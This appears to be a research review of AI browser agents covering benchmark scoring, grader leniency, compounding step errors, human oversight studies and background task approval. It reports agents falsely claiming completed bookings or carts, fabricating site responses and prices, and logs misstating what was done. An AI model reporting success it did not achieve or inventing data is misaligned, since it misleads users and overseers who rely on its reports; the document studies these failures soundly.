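Desktop scores are a poor guide to performance on live websites. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Microsoft's Mage team, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 75.0 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier version of the desktop test, where people score 72.4. The same model completed 6.5 per cent of ClawBench. Current models are very likely better than their predecessors at web errands too, but the desktop results can't show by how much.

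### One benchmark, many different tests

Scores published under the same benchmark name can differ widely. By August 2025, several companies had reported success rates near 90 per cent on WebVoyager. *WebSight* (2025) lists Browserable at 90.4 per cent, Browser Use at 89.1 per cent and its own agent at 68 per cent. However, WebSight's agent attempted only a 50-task selection, from which another company had removed tasks that were no longer possible.

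*Surfer 2* (2025) used 590 tasks. Its developers moved everything that depended on Google Search to Bing, sent traffic through changing addresses to avoid being blocked, and replaced the single AI grader with a majority vote of three. Each choice is defensible, but together they make the test different from the original.

The tasks can also be ambiguous. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) rewrote them to name the required website and set common rules for retries and blocked pages. With those rules, human graders agreed with one another 95.9 per cent of the time.

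### False completion reports

When an agent reports that it failed, the user loses some time. A false report of success can do more harm, because the user stops thinking about the task. If the agent in the earlier example reported booking a table at Lina's but the restaurant had no record of it, the user might not find out until they arrived.

The Mage team has the best evidence that graders miss such reports. It rebuilt all 15 WebVoyager sites as local copies and ran agents on the full 643 tasks. Its grader checks that the agent visited the necessary pages and used the necessary controls, then compares the answer and the site's database with the correct result. All five small models with published scores from the live sites scored lower on the copies.

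| Model | Published live score | Score on the copies | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 68.0% | 12.8 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% | 47.1% | 27.0 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 46.8% | 31.4 |
| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2% | 42.6% | 32.6 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 33.1 |

To find the reason, the team examined agents' traces under both graders. The usual live grader receives only the final screenshot and the agent's written answer, with instructions to accept the answer when the screenshot is inconclusive. It missed three kinds of failure. Some agents answered from a search result or from memory without opening the page that held the evidence. Others searched the right site but never set the filters, and offered the first plausible result even though it broke one of the user's conditions. A third group filled in a form or clicked a preliminary button and reported success, although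 the database showed an empty cart or no booking.

Only the third pattern is strictly a false completion report. An answer taken from a search result may well be correct and would satisfy a user who wanted a fact, but the stricter grader fails it because the agent didn't do the browsing that the task was meant to test. Part of the drop therefore reflects a narrower definition of success.

Besides using different graders, the two sets of scores came from different setups. Each developer ran its own live tests, with its own software and its own way of handling blocked pages, whereas the Mage team ran every model under the same settings. The copies contain some AI-generated text and images where the original records were incomplete. They also have no bot checks, which should make them easier than the live sites and so hide part of the effect of stricter grading. Because of these differences,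 the scores don't show that 13 to 33 per cent of agents' reported successes are false. All five models are also small and open, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to the agents in Chrome or ChatGPT.

To isolate the grader's effect, researchers have to grade the same runs twice. Jang and colleagues did this in Odysseys, comparing their requirement-by-requirement grader with the one from Online-Mind2Web, which gives a single verdict on the whole run. The change moved scores by up to 12 points, but in both directions:

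- Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.0 per cent with the single verdict and 44.5 with separate requirements.
- GPT-5.4 scored 21.5 and 33.5.
- Qwen-3.5-4B, a much weaker model, scored 18.3 and 10.7.

People then labelled 120 of Opus's runs. By their labels, about 16 per cent of the runs that the single-verdict grader had passed were failures, and the grader had failed about 30 per cent of the successful runs. The two errors partly cancel out in an average, so a benchmark score can look reasonable while many individual verdicts are wrong. A lenient grader inflates the scores of agents that write convincing answers, and a crude one can fail agents that completed long, complicated tasks correctly.

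The harness causes some false reports. In the software Han built on, the model was told that ending its text with a line break would submit it, but the software never pressed Enter. This affected 22 per cent of the model's typing actions. The model could reasonably report that it had sent a form that was still on the page.

The model can also answer without having seen the data on the website. In one of Han's runs, it wrote out an entire session in a single reply, including imaginary responses from the website, and submitted a final answer at the first step. To prevent this, Han then kept only the first action in each reply. In another run, an early version of the agent met a bot check and answered from memory.

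Agents can also mistake a success for a failure. When Han's agent clicked successfully inside an embedded frame, the harness at first reported that nothing had changed, so the agent abandoned an action that had worked. On a payment page, the same error could lead an agent to place an order twice.

Training may make the problem worse. The Mage team warns that graders relying on screenshots can reward quick, persuasive answers over thorough work. If a developer uses such a grader to choose which runs to train a model on, the model will learn from false reports as well as real successes.

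As in the booking example, the most direct protection is for the agent to check the site again after the last step. It can usually open the account's list of orders or bookings and look for the new entry. A person watching the agent may or may not notice that the entry is missing.

### Why small errors add up

Even a low error rate at each step can make an agent likely to fail a long task. If the agent must get all n steps right, and has the same chance p of getting each one right regardless of how it does on the others, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

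If each step succeeds independently and a single error fails the task, an agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will finish about 61 per cent of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰). At 98 per cent accuracy per step, it will finish about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰). To finish 90 per cent, it would need about 99.8 per cent accuracy per step.

The formula applies a single error rate to every step, but some steps are far harder than others. Claude Opus 4.6 took 81 steps per Odysseys task on average, and 0.99⁸¹ is 44 per cent, almost exactly its success rate. But the formula doesn't fit the results when tasks are separated by difficulty. Even the simplest tasks needed about 15 steps, so the formula predicts at most 86 per cent success on easy tasks, and Opus completed 98 per cent of them. Runs were limited to 100 steps, so the formula predicts at least 37 per cent success on hard tasks, and Opus completed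 11 per cent of them.

Real agents also recover from mistakes, which the formula rules out. Suppose an agent errs on 2 per cent of steps but notices and repairs half of its errors. Only 1 per cent of steps then do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36 to 61 per cent. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the figure is about 90 per cent. (This ignores the extra steps that the repairs take.)

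Jang and colleagues recorded several inventive ways in which agents recovered from failures. In 23 runs, when a shop's page failed to display, GPT-5.4 found the product's details in the page's source code. When a site refused access, Opus sometimes looked for an archived copy. Opus completed many more tasks when it was allowed 200 steps instead of 100, but the weaker Qwen 3.5 gained little from the extra steps.

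Agents that keep trying don't always recover. In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. Many of the extra calls were repeated attempts to get past a bot check or reach the final submission.

One error also makes others more likely. Han's model sometimes added a stray formatting marker to the text it typed, so searches on the site returned no results. The harness fed each reply back into the model's history, and the marker kept reappearing at later steps. The marker affected 15 of 305 runs. Han could score 13 of those, and one succeeded, compared with 42 per cent of the unaffected runs.

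When errors are correlated, an agent can complete more tasks at the same average error rate, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks of 50 steps each, getting 99.8 per cent of steps right on 90 of them and only about 82 per cent on the other 10, where something about the site makes it fail more often. Its average would be 98 per cent, for which the formula predicts 36 completed tasks, but it would complete about 81, nearly all from the first group.

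The drawback is that trying again helps less than it would if failures were independent. With independent failures, an agent that succeeds 36 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in three attempts about 74 per cent of the time. In the imaginary example, the 10 difficult tasks would still fail on almost every attempt. Switching to another model may not help either, since eight models all failed on the same 68 ClawBench tasks.

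## Does watching an agent work help people catch its mistakes?

People who watch an agent catch some of its mistakes and miss many. They are best at catching errors that are visible on the page, such as an extra item in a basket, and worst at noticing when it guesses or leaves something out. In one test where people oversaw live web tasks, 16 of 31 finished attempts gave a wrong result. People who notice a mistake can't always fix it, and a clearer display can make them more confident without helping them find more errors. Most of the studies are small, and several used recordings or simulations instead of a live browser.

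### What the user sees

OpenAI's Operator had most of the usual features of visible execution when it launched in January 2025. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes a chat window that contained a small live picture of the cloud browser. The user could enlarge the picture, take control for steps such as signing in, then hand control back. Manus, a competing agent, showed more of its work, with progress indicators and a detailed log that linked to intermediate results.

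Operator also had a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks entirely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises these OpenAI rules.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, kept these controls and added a running narration of its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), users could interrupt to change the instructions, ask for a progress summary, or stop the task and keep the partial results. They took over the browser to sign in to websites, and OpenAI promised not to collect or store what they typed while in control, since the model doesn't need passwords. Users had to actively oversee the agent when it sent an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. The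 phone app notified users when a task was done, so OpenAI evidently didn't expect them to watch all of it.

In Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, the agent worked in the user's own tabs. A picture from the launch shows a shop's page on the left and ChatGPT's reasons for choosing each item on the right. OpenAI advised users to monitor the agent and to consider running it logged out to limit what it could do in their name. The agent also paused on banking sites, which could confirm that someone was at the screen but probably not that they were reading it.

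Among the current products, auto browse and Claude in Chrome likewise work in tabs that the user can watch.

Suppose an agent books the table at Lina's in a split view, with the live page on one side and a list of steps on the other. The user would see roughly this:

| Step | What the user sees | What the user could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Request and first page | The restaurant's website opens | A different restaurant with the same name |
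| 3. "Reservations" link | The booking page loads | Very little |
| 4. Reading the form | Nothing moves for a few seconds | Nothing |
| 5. Party size | The box changes to 4, though no menu opens | A wrong number |
| 6. Date and time | The form shows 18 December, then 7.00 | The change from 7.30, and the free table at 8.15 |
| 7. Contact details | Three boxes fill within seconds | A mistyped number, perhaps after the page has read it |
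| 8. Card number | The agent stops and hands over the browser | The no-show fee, before entering the card |
| 9. Confirmation | A summary, then the site's response | The 7.00 booking, or an error page |

Step 6 matters most and is easy to miss. The list of steps might read "Selected an available time", which is true but leaves out that the user asked for a different time. To catch the change early, the user has to look at the page during the few seconds before the agent moves on.

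Some systems also let the user correct the agent before it starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that drafts a plan and waits for the user to edit and accept it. In the paper's example, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link and the pick-up point in the plan, later takes over the browser to choose a different seat, and enters the payment details when the agent asks. While the agent works, the interface animates each upcoming action on the live page and collapses the finished steps. With a plan like this, the user at Lina's could have added an instruction to take the later table if 7.30 was full.

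### Which mistakes people notice

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee Magentic-UI. Twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plans, watch the live browser, take over and try again. The researchers excluded attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

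- One of nine attempts to add a Hawaiian pizza to a basket ended wrongly.
- Five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site ended wrongly.
- Ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended wrongly.

The pizza error shows the danger of relying on the log of steps. One participant had asked for garlic puffs and fries as well as pizza. The log falsely reported that all three items were in the basket, and the participant believed it, even though the browser on the same screen showed only two.

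The other errors were harder to see. On the recipe site, the agent usually didn't scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section, so the missing recipes never appeared on the screen. For the aquarium, it couldn't find the youth price in six attempts and made up an estimate, which three of the six people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

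The researchers encouraged participants to divide their attention, so these results apply more to occasional checking than to steady watching. Divided attention may be realistic, since eight of the twelve participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked, largely because it was slow.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built web pages with 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw the agent Operator on eight more, watching one task at a time. The researchers simulated this oversight with recorded video. Participants let the video run to approve Operator's actions, or skipped the task to object.

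People avoided more of the traps as overseers than when they worked alone. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes rose from 33 to 80 per cent, and of trick questions from 45 to 82 per cent. Across the 16 patterns, the rate rose for ten, stayed at 100 per cent for four and fell for two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, which includes the four ties.)

However, much of this gain may have come from Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People overseeing it avoided those 11 at least 91 per cent of the time, but their rates on the other five ranged from 25 to 82 per cent. Comparing them with people working alone therefore can't show how much watching helped.

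The participants were slightly less aware of the dark patterns when they oversaw the agent. They reported noticing nothing in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people follow the agent's path and stop looking at the rest of the page. One participant said of the products on offer, "I did not even see other ones." Participants often avoided a trap by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They lost nothing by ending a task in the experiment, but a real user would still need the item or booking.

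Programmers who oversee coding agents have a similar difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Software is easier to check than a restaurant booking, because a programmer can rerun it as often as necessary, while a user has to find the reservation record or call the restaurant.

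### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

In the aquarium task, five people caught an error, but none of them got the right answer. Three noticed the invented price. The other two noticed the assumption about residency and asked for the residents' price, which the agent failed to provide.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in a larger study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Forty-eight people used agents on the live web under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening during the task did not improve as much,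 which suggests that shared planning works mainly by preventing mistakes.

The largest experiment casts some doubt on planning too. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed how 248 people recruited online handled six simulated errands, including exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. An older model, GPT-3.5, drafted a plan for each errand and then carried it out. Of the four groups of participants, one could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action, one could do both, and one could only accept what the agent did.

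On average, the agent reached the correct result in 54 per cent of errands when nobody could intervene and 56 per cent when people could do so at both stages. The difference was not statistically significant. The averages conceal opposite effects in different errands:

- In the currency exchange, the draft plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. It failed every time when people could not edit the plan. When they could, it succeeded in 10 to 13 per cent of cases.
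- In a trip to Japan, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3 to 6 per cent when the agent acted alone and 22 to 23 per cent when people checked each action.
- In the alarm errand, the plan was already correct. The success rate was 89 to 95 per cent when people left it alone and 75 to 82 per cent when they could edit it.

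Most participants intervened. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so. They fixed some errors but introduced others. The plans had to follow a strict format in which a badly divided step could lose an action, so the format may have caused some of the new errors. Participants also worked in a chat window connected to simulated services, with no web page to look at, so the result is better evidence about checking plans and proposed actions than about watching a browser.

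People seem to fix mistakes most easily when they can do the step themselves. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks on real websites with an agent they could pause or override. Participants stepped in when the agent chose the wrong element, repeated the same useless action or got stuck on a dropdown menu. They also corrected its choices when it ignored a condition, such as a $100 limit on shoes, or when their own request had been vague. Some realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.

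On the ten tasks that everyone did, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. The study's overall totals imply a larger human share, about a third of all steps, so the exact proportion is uncertain. Some people hardly intervened, some alternated with the agent throughout, some made an early correction and handed control back, and others stepped in late and finished the task themselves.

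The agent in that study ran on CowPilot, a browser extension for sharing web tasks between a person and a model. In the tool's first evaluation, reported in *CowPilot* (2025), three of its developers acted as the users on 27 tasks. Developers know where their agent tends to fail, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary users.

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people sharing a creative workspace with an agent, found that those who were unsure how to intervene stopped the agent. So a stop button is useful even to someone who can't say what has gone wrong, but using it leaves the task unfinished.

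### Whether trust matches accuracy

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used finished runs instead of live ones to measure whether users' trust matched an agent's accuracy, meaning that they accepted correct results, rejected wrong ones, and felt less sure in doubtful cases. Twelve new participants had about five minutes per question to judge whether Magentic-UI had answered it correctly, and half the answers were wrong. Participants used the original display for some questions and a new one for others. The new display listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and showed the agent's assumptions.

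| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. People caught just over half of the wrong answers with either display. With the original display, they felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That difference disappeared with the new display, perhaps because a column of green ticks looks reassuring even when the agent has ticked a requirement it didn't meet. People who found an error took 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the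 original. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

An earlier test by the same team suggests why seeing the process can mislead. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of requirements and assumptions, they recognised 65 per cent. The questions differed between the summaries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and an agent can do that and still misread a price.

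In He and colleagues' study, taking part in the work did not make people's trust more accurate. The clearest case was the flawed currency plan. Among people who could not edit it, 80 to 89 per cent trusted it to give the correct outcome, but it never did. The measure is less convincing for other errands because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, yet one such plan, for paying a credit card bill, led to the right result more than 70 per cent of the time. Measuring trust in the finished result avoids this problem, and people judged the result correctly in about 65 per cent of cases whether or not they had checked each action.

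The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also reported about the same confidence on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Some people notice a warning sign and carry on anyway. One of the Microsoft team's participants saw that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### What watching is worth

The main argument for visible execution is that a user can correct an agent before a small error grows. Guo and colleagues' recordings support part of this, since users did redirect agents in the middle of tasks, often over preferences they hadn't stated. The recordings don't show how many errors users missed. Mozannar and colleagues make a similar case for agreeing on a plan first. They hypothesise that, because a task can take hours, a misunderstanding is easier to resolve at the beginning than at the end. Chen and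 colleagues' results support this, while He and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on whether the draft plan has a fault that people can recognise.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, because reviewing only the output doesn't reliably catch errors and no test before release can cover every sequence of actions. Both premises are reasonable, but they don't show that live supervision catches the errors that output review misses, and the aquarium and recipe tasks suggest that it often doesn't.

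Supporters also hope that watching an agent teaches people what it can and can't do. Eight of the twelve participants in the first Magentic-UI study expected to learn this with more time, and then to check only where it mattered. Nobody in these studies measured whether that happens, and the sessions run by Grunde-McLaughlin, Tang and Shome and their colleagues lasted about an hour, too short to find out.

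Experience may also lead people to watch less. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they stepped back as their confidence in an agent grew and watched more closely when the risk was higher. This is sensible if their confidence is justified. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated watching in real time as optional because they gave agents fairly small tasks and could review the work afterwards. Their experience may not apply to agentic browsers, since 12 of them worked for one company and code is easier to undo than a payment. People may also behave differently from how they describe themselves in interviews.

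Agents can act faster than people can follow. Eight of Tang and colleagues' 22 participants described switching between Operator's written plan and its live actions, often missing an action because the screen had already changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Slowing the agent down would help people follow its actions but wouldn't explain its choices. Shome and colleagues watched 31 beginners use Operator and Manus. They found that most completed the deliberately simple tasks, but that the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication. Adding explanations to the screen could therefore make the agent's work harder to follow.

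*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) extends the argument about speed to agents that work at superhuman speed and in groups, where a person could not follow the work at all. It also argues that oversight can remove much of the benefit of an agent that works by itself. That already matters for ordinary errands. In Guo and colleagues' standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24, so a user who did nothing else while the agent worked spent almost two minutes on a task they might have done faster alone. The study didn't time people working without the agent, so it can't show whether the agent saved them time.

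He and colleagues did measure some of the burden of taking part. Participating in planning raised people's ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and participating in execution raised their ratings of effort. The researchers paid people who did both for ten minutes beyond the planned half-hour. The burden would be much greater for long tasks, since a run of 100 steps can take half an hour. Attention seems very likely to fade over that time, but none of these experiments measured how well people watch a browser agent for that long.

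These drawbacks are a reason to direct people's attention to a few moments instead of asking them to watch everything. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. Participants in the Microsoft studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. At Lina's, a line reading "7.30 was full, so I chose 7.00" would help more than a live picture of the form.

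Guo and colleagues trained models on their recordings to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene, and built the predictions into a live agent. Users rated this agent 36.8 per cent more useful than the ordinary version. That rating measures satisfaction and doesn't show whether they caught more mistakes.

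## How does an agent work out of sight, and when does it stop to ask?

A background agent runs the same loop as a visible one, in a browser that the user doesn't have to watch. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for long tasks, pauses when it needs information, a sign-in, or approval for a consequential action, and waits for the user to answer. The user can do something else while the agent works, but they find out about mistakes late, approve actions without having seen what led to them, and leave logged-in sessions on OpenAI's computers.

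### From request to report

An agent that works in view can rely on an open window and a user nearby, but a background system has to store its jobs. It keeps them in a queue, which is a list of jobs waiting to start. Each entry includes the job's instructions, the time or event that should start it and the accounts it may use. When a job's turn comes, the system opens a browser and the agent begins to observe and act as usual.

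In ChatGPT Work, a user can start a job at once or set it up as Scheduled Task. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes several kinds:

- A one-time task runs once, at a time the user chooses.
- A recurring task repeats, at most once an hour on paid plans and once a day on the free plan.
- A monitoring task looks for a change, such as the delivery of a parcel. It can use what it found on earlier runs.
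- An event-triggered task starts when something happens in a connected app, such as a new message in Gmail or in a Slack channel.

Users can have 3 to 15 of these tasks active, depending on their plan. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour in total, day and night. Messages from other people start many of these runs, so an agent may read a stranger's email while its user is asleep.

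Cloud jobs continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of a browser if the app can do the job directly, and OpenAI advises users to prefer apps where possible.

Other jobs run on the user's own machine. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three ways ChatGPT can work from the desktop app. It can operate other desktop apps, use the app's built-in browser, or use the user's regular Chrome with its existing sign-ins. The computer has to stay on for any task that needs local files.

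Anthropic's two browser products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork's built-in browser, also run on the user's computer. Google's Spark assistant, like Claude in Chrome, uses the user's existing logins. The local products avoid putting new sessions on a provider's servers, but they can't work overnight if the laptop is switched off.

To pause an agent and resume it later, a system has to save the agent's state, which includes the request, the history of what the agent has seen and done, and the browser's cookies and open pages. The history is easy to keep because the model does nothing between turns, and the harness can delay the next turn. The website's state is harder to preserve because its server may end the session or release a reserved table during the pause. OpenAI warned users of its retired ChatGPT agent that after they had taken over the browser, the agent might have to re-establish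 the run or ask them again.

Saved state also lets the user switch devices. Since the launch of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI has synced cloud tasks across the web, phones and desktop.

A system that runs several tasks at once has to keep them apart. OpenAI's cloud service for coding gives each task its own isolated workspace, according to the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. A website may not separate tasks this way. For example, two agents signed in to the same shop account would probably put their items in the same basket.

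Scheduled Tasks can notify the user by push message, email or both. Each task's latest result and run history appear in a tab that OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* compares to an inbox.

### What makes the agent pause

An agent may pause because of a fixed rule about a type of action, the model's own judgement, the user's settings or an administrator's policy. Most products combine them.

As a fixed rule, the agent in ChatGPT's cloud browser stops at the login page and the user enters the password. OpenAI has also designed the agent to ask before any action, such as confirming a booking or making a payment, that could be hard to reverse or would create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment.

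The second rule is harder to apply than the first. Ordinary code can recognise a new web address and stop the agent from opening it, but it can't easily determine whether a button marked "Continue" leads to another form or places an order. The model often has to decide. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, so at least some of those requests depended on the model recognising when to ask.

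Other pauses depend only on the model's judgement, such as when the agent asks about a vague request or asks the user to take over because it is stuck. A rule about consequential actions would not stop the agent from selecting a time in a form, because that is easy to undo. The agent would therefore ask about the change from 7.30 to 7.00 at Lina's only if the model judged that the difference mattered to the user.

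User settings can change how often an agent stops to ask. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website in the cloud browser. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against. If the user allows or blocks a particular site, that choice overrides the general setting.

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes finer settings for agents that colleagues share. Users can require an agent to ask permission before steps they choose, such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event.

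A user can also put limits in the request itself. OpenAI's sample instructions for a daily meeting brief tell ChatGPT to prepare it "without sending messages or changing events". That limit works only if the model follows it, whereas a setting that the software enforces holds even when the model misreads the request.

In a workplace, an administrator may decide what an agent can do before the user does. OpenAI lets administrators restrict sensitive actions in connected systems and control which networks the cloud agents can reach. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, nobody can create event-triggered tasks until an administrator allows them. Administrators may also control lasting permissions, which let an agent repeat the same kind of action without asking the user on every run.

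Since October 2026, administrators have been able to give particular groups of staff access to plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software. Access to a plugin doesn't remove the approval requirements for each action. An automated reviewer also checks important actions in connected tools.

### When the user does not answer

If the user doesn't answer a request, the task stops. ChatGPT keeps it paused until the user reviews the proposed action, and OpenAI's instructions include no deadline after which the agent would proceed alone. This is a sensible default for a payment, but prices change and restaurant tables get booked while the agent waits, so a user who answers late may approve something that is no longer available.

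These waits have become more common as the cloud browser has become more capable. At launch in July 2026, it worked only on public pages, and a task ended if it reached a login or payment page, according to an early version of OpenAI's instructions. The agent now pauses at a login page and can resume once the user has signed in.

One unanswered request can also hold up recurring work. Suppose a task writes a report every weekday and asks on Monday for permission to email it. If the user is away until Thursday, the reports for Tuesday and Wednesday probably won't arrive either, and the task will look broken. OpenAI tells users whose event-triggered tasks have stopped responding to check for a pending approval.

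At launch, OpenAI listed a fault in its iPhone app that could make a task look paused even after the user had approved an action. It advised people to reopen the conversation or continue on the web. Someone who restarted a booking task instead might have made the booking twice.

### Booking the table from a phone

Suppose the user is on the way to the office and asks ChatGPT Work, which is on its default settings, to book the table at Lina's. The times below are invented.

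| Time | What the agent does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 8.50 | Asks to open Lina's website | A permission request, which the user accepts |
| 8.52 | Finds 7.30 full and picks 7.00, though 8.15 is also free | Nothing, unless they open the conversation |
| 8.53 | Types the name, telephone number and email address | Nothing, unless the agent treats this as consequential and asks |
| 8.54 | Reaches the card field and pauses | A request to take over the browser, which arrives during a meeting |
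| 11.10 | Hands over the browser | The half-filled form, with 7.00 selected |
| 11.13 | Takes the browser back and pauses before "Confirm reservation" | A request showing the restaurant, date, time, party size and fee |
| 11.14 | Clicks the button and checks the site's response | A final report of a booking, or of an error because the table has gone |

In this example, the agent works for about five minutes, but the booking takes nearly two and a half hours, almost all of it spent in a single pause.

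A user watching a split screen could have caught the change at 8.52, when the 8.15 table was still free. A user whose agent works in the background couldn't catch it until 11.10, and then only if they checked the rest of the form as well as the card field. If the agent already had the card details, the user couldn't catch it until the confirmation request. By then the later table may have gone, so refusing could leave them without a table.

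The user could have prevented this by adding "ask me if 7.30 is full" to the request. The agent would then have paused at 8.52, perhaps just before the meeting. But people can't anticipate every choice a website will present, and they may discover a preference only when they see the agent choosing, as with the toothpaste brands.

### What the user gains

Background work saves the user's attention even when the agent is slow. Watching three half-hour runs one after another would take an hour and a half, but all three could run at once in the background and finish in half an hour while the user did something else.

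Working in the background also makes recurring tasks practical, since few people would watch an agent check the same dashboard every morning. Ars Technica describes Scheduled Tasks as a souped-up version of cron jobs, the timed commands that computer administrators have used for decades. A cron job runs the same commands every time, whereas an agent chooses its steps anew on each run. The agent can therefore cope with a redesigned page, but it can also fail in ways it didn't on earlier runs.

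The published figures for time saved come from OpenAI and its customers. Ankur Bhatt, who works on AI engineering at the software company Rippling, said that an agent now does sales research in the background that used to take each salesperson five or six hours a week. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Work cut the time its own finance team needs to close the monthly accounts and prepare forecasts from days to hours. Neither figure comes with an error rate or the number of hours staff spent checking the work.

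Checking the agent's work can use up a good part of the time saved. People who judged finished Magentic-UI runs took almost four minutes per answer. At that pace, ten background tasks would take nearly 40 minutes to check.

The benefit is clearest when a mistake would do little harm. The MacStories reviewer wanted ChatGPT to check analytics and see whether new sponsors had booked advertising on the site's podcasts, which meant clicking through websites that require a login. An agent that only reads such pages can report a wrong number, but it can't buy or cancel anything by mistake.

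### What the user gives up

Errors in background work can spread before anyone sees them. If an agent misreads a column in a spreadsheet, it may use the wrong figure in a chart, a slide and a summary before the user opens any of them. A user watching the agent work might still miss the first error, but an alert one could stop the later steps.

Recurring tasks add to this risk. If each daily run had an independent 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad run in 20 working days would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A constant fault would spoil every run. OpenAI therefore recommends running a task once and correcting the result before scheduling it. A trial run can reveal a constant fault, but not one that appears when the website changes a month later.

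Approval requests also arrive without their context. OpenAI's launch instructions told users to check four things before they confirmed an action:

- the website and the intended recipient
- the item, service, date or reservation details
- any change to a price or an account
- the action that ChatGPT proposed to take.

At Lina's, a request with all four would show a table for four at 7.00 on 18 December. Every detail would be accurate, but the user would have to remember asking for 7.30 and wouldn't learn that 8.15 had been free. A line explaining the change would help here too. Experiments on how well people judge such requests have had mixed results.

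When an agent works in the background in the cloud, a remote machine also keeps access to the user's accounts. According to OpenAI, passwords go directly to the remote browser through a secure form, the model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. But the login session stays active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the browser's data, so the agent may be able to open the account weeks later without another sign-in. This is why Notebookcheck argues that the password is not the problem.

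A user who signs in for a single errand should therefore clear that site's data afterwards. Doing the same for a recurring task would mean signing in again before each run, so the most convenient tasks also keep an account signed in the longest.

Since September 2026, Enterprise administrators have been able to set up connections to outside services for a whole team, so members don't each have to connect their own accounts. The connected account then determines what a shared task can read or change. If that account has wide access, a task can reach more than some of its users could on their own.

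### What a log or recording restores

A log lets the user review the steps they didn't watch. If the confirmation from Lina's shows the wrong time, the log can show whether the user mistyped the request, the site had no table, or the agent chose badly. Although the 8.15 table is lost, the log can help the user write a better request next time.

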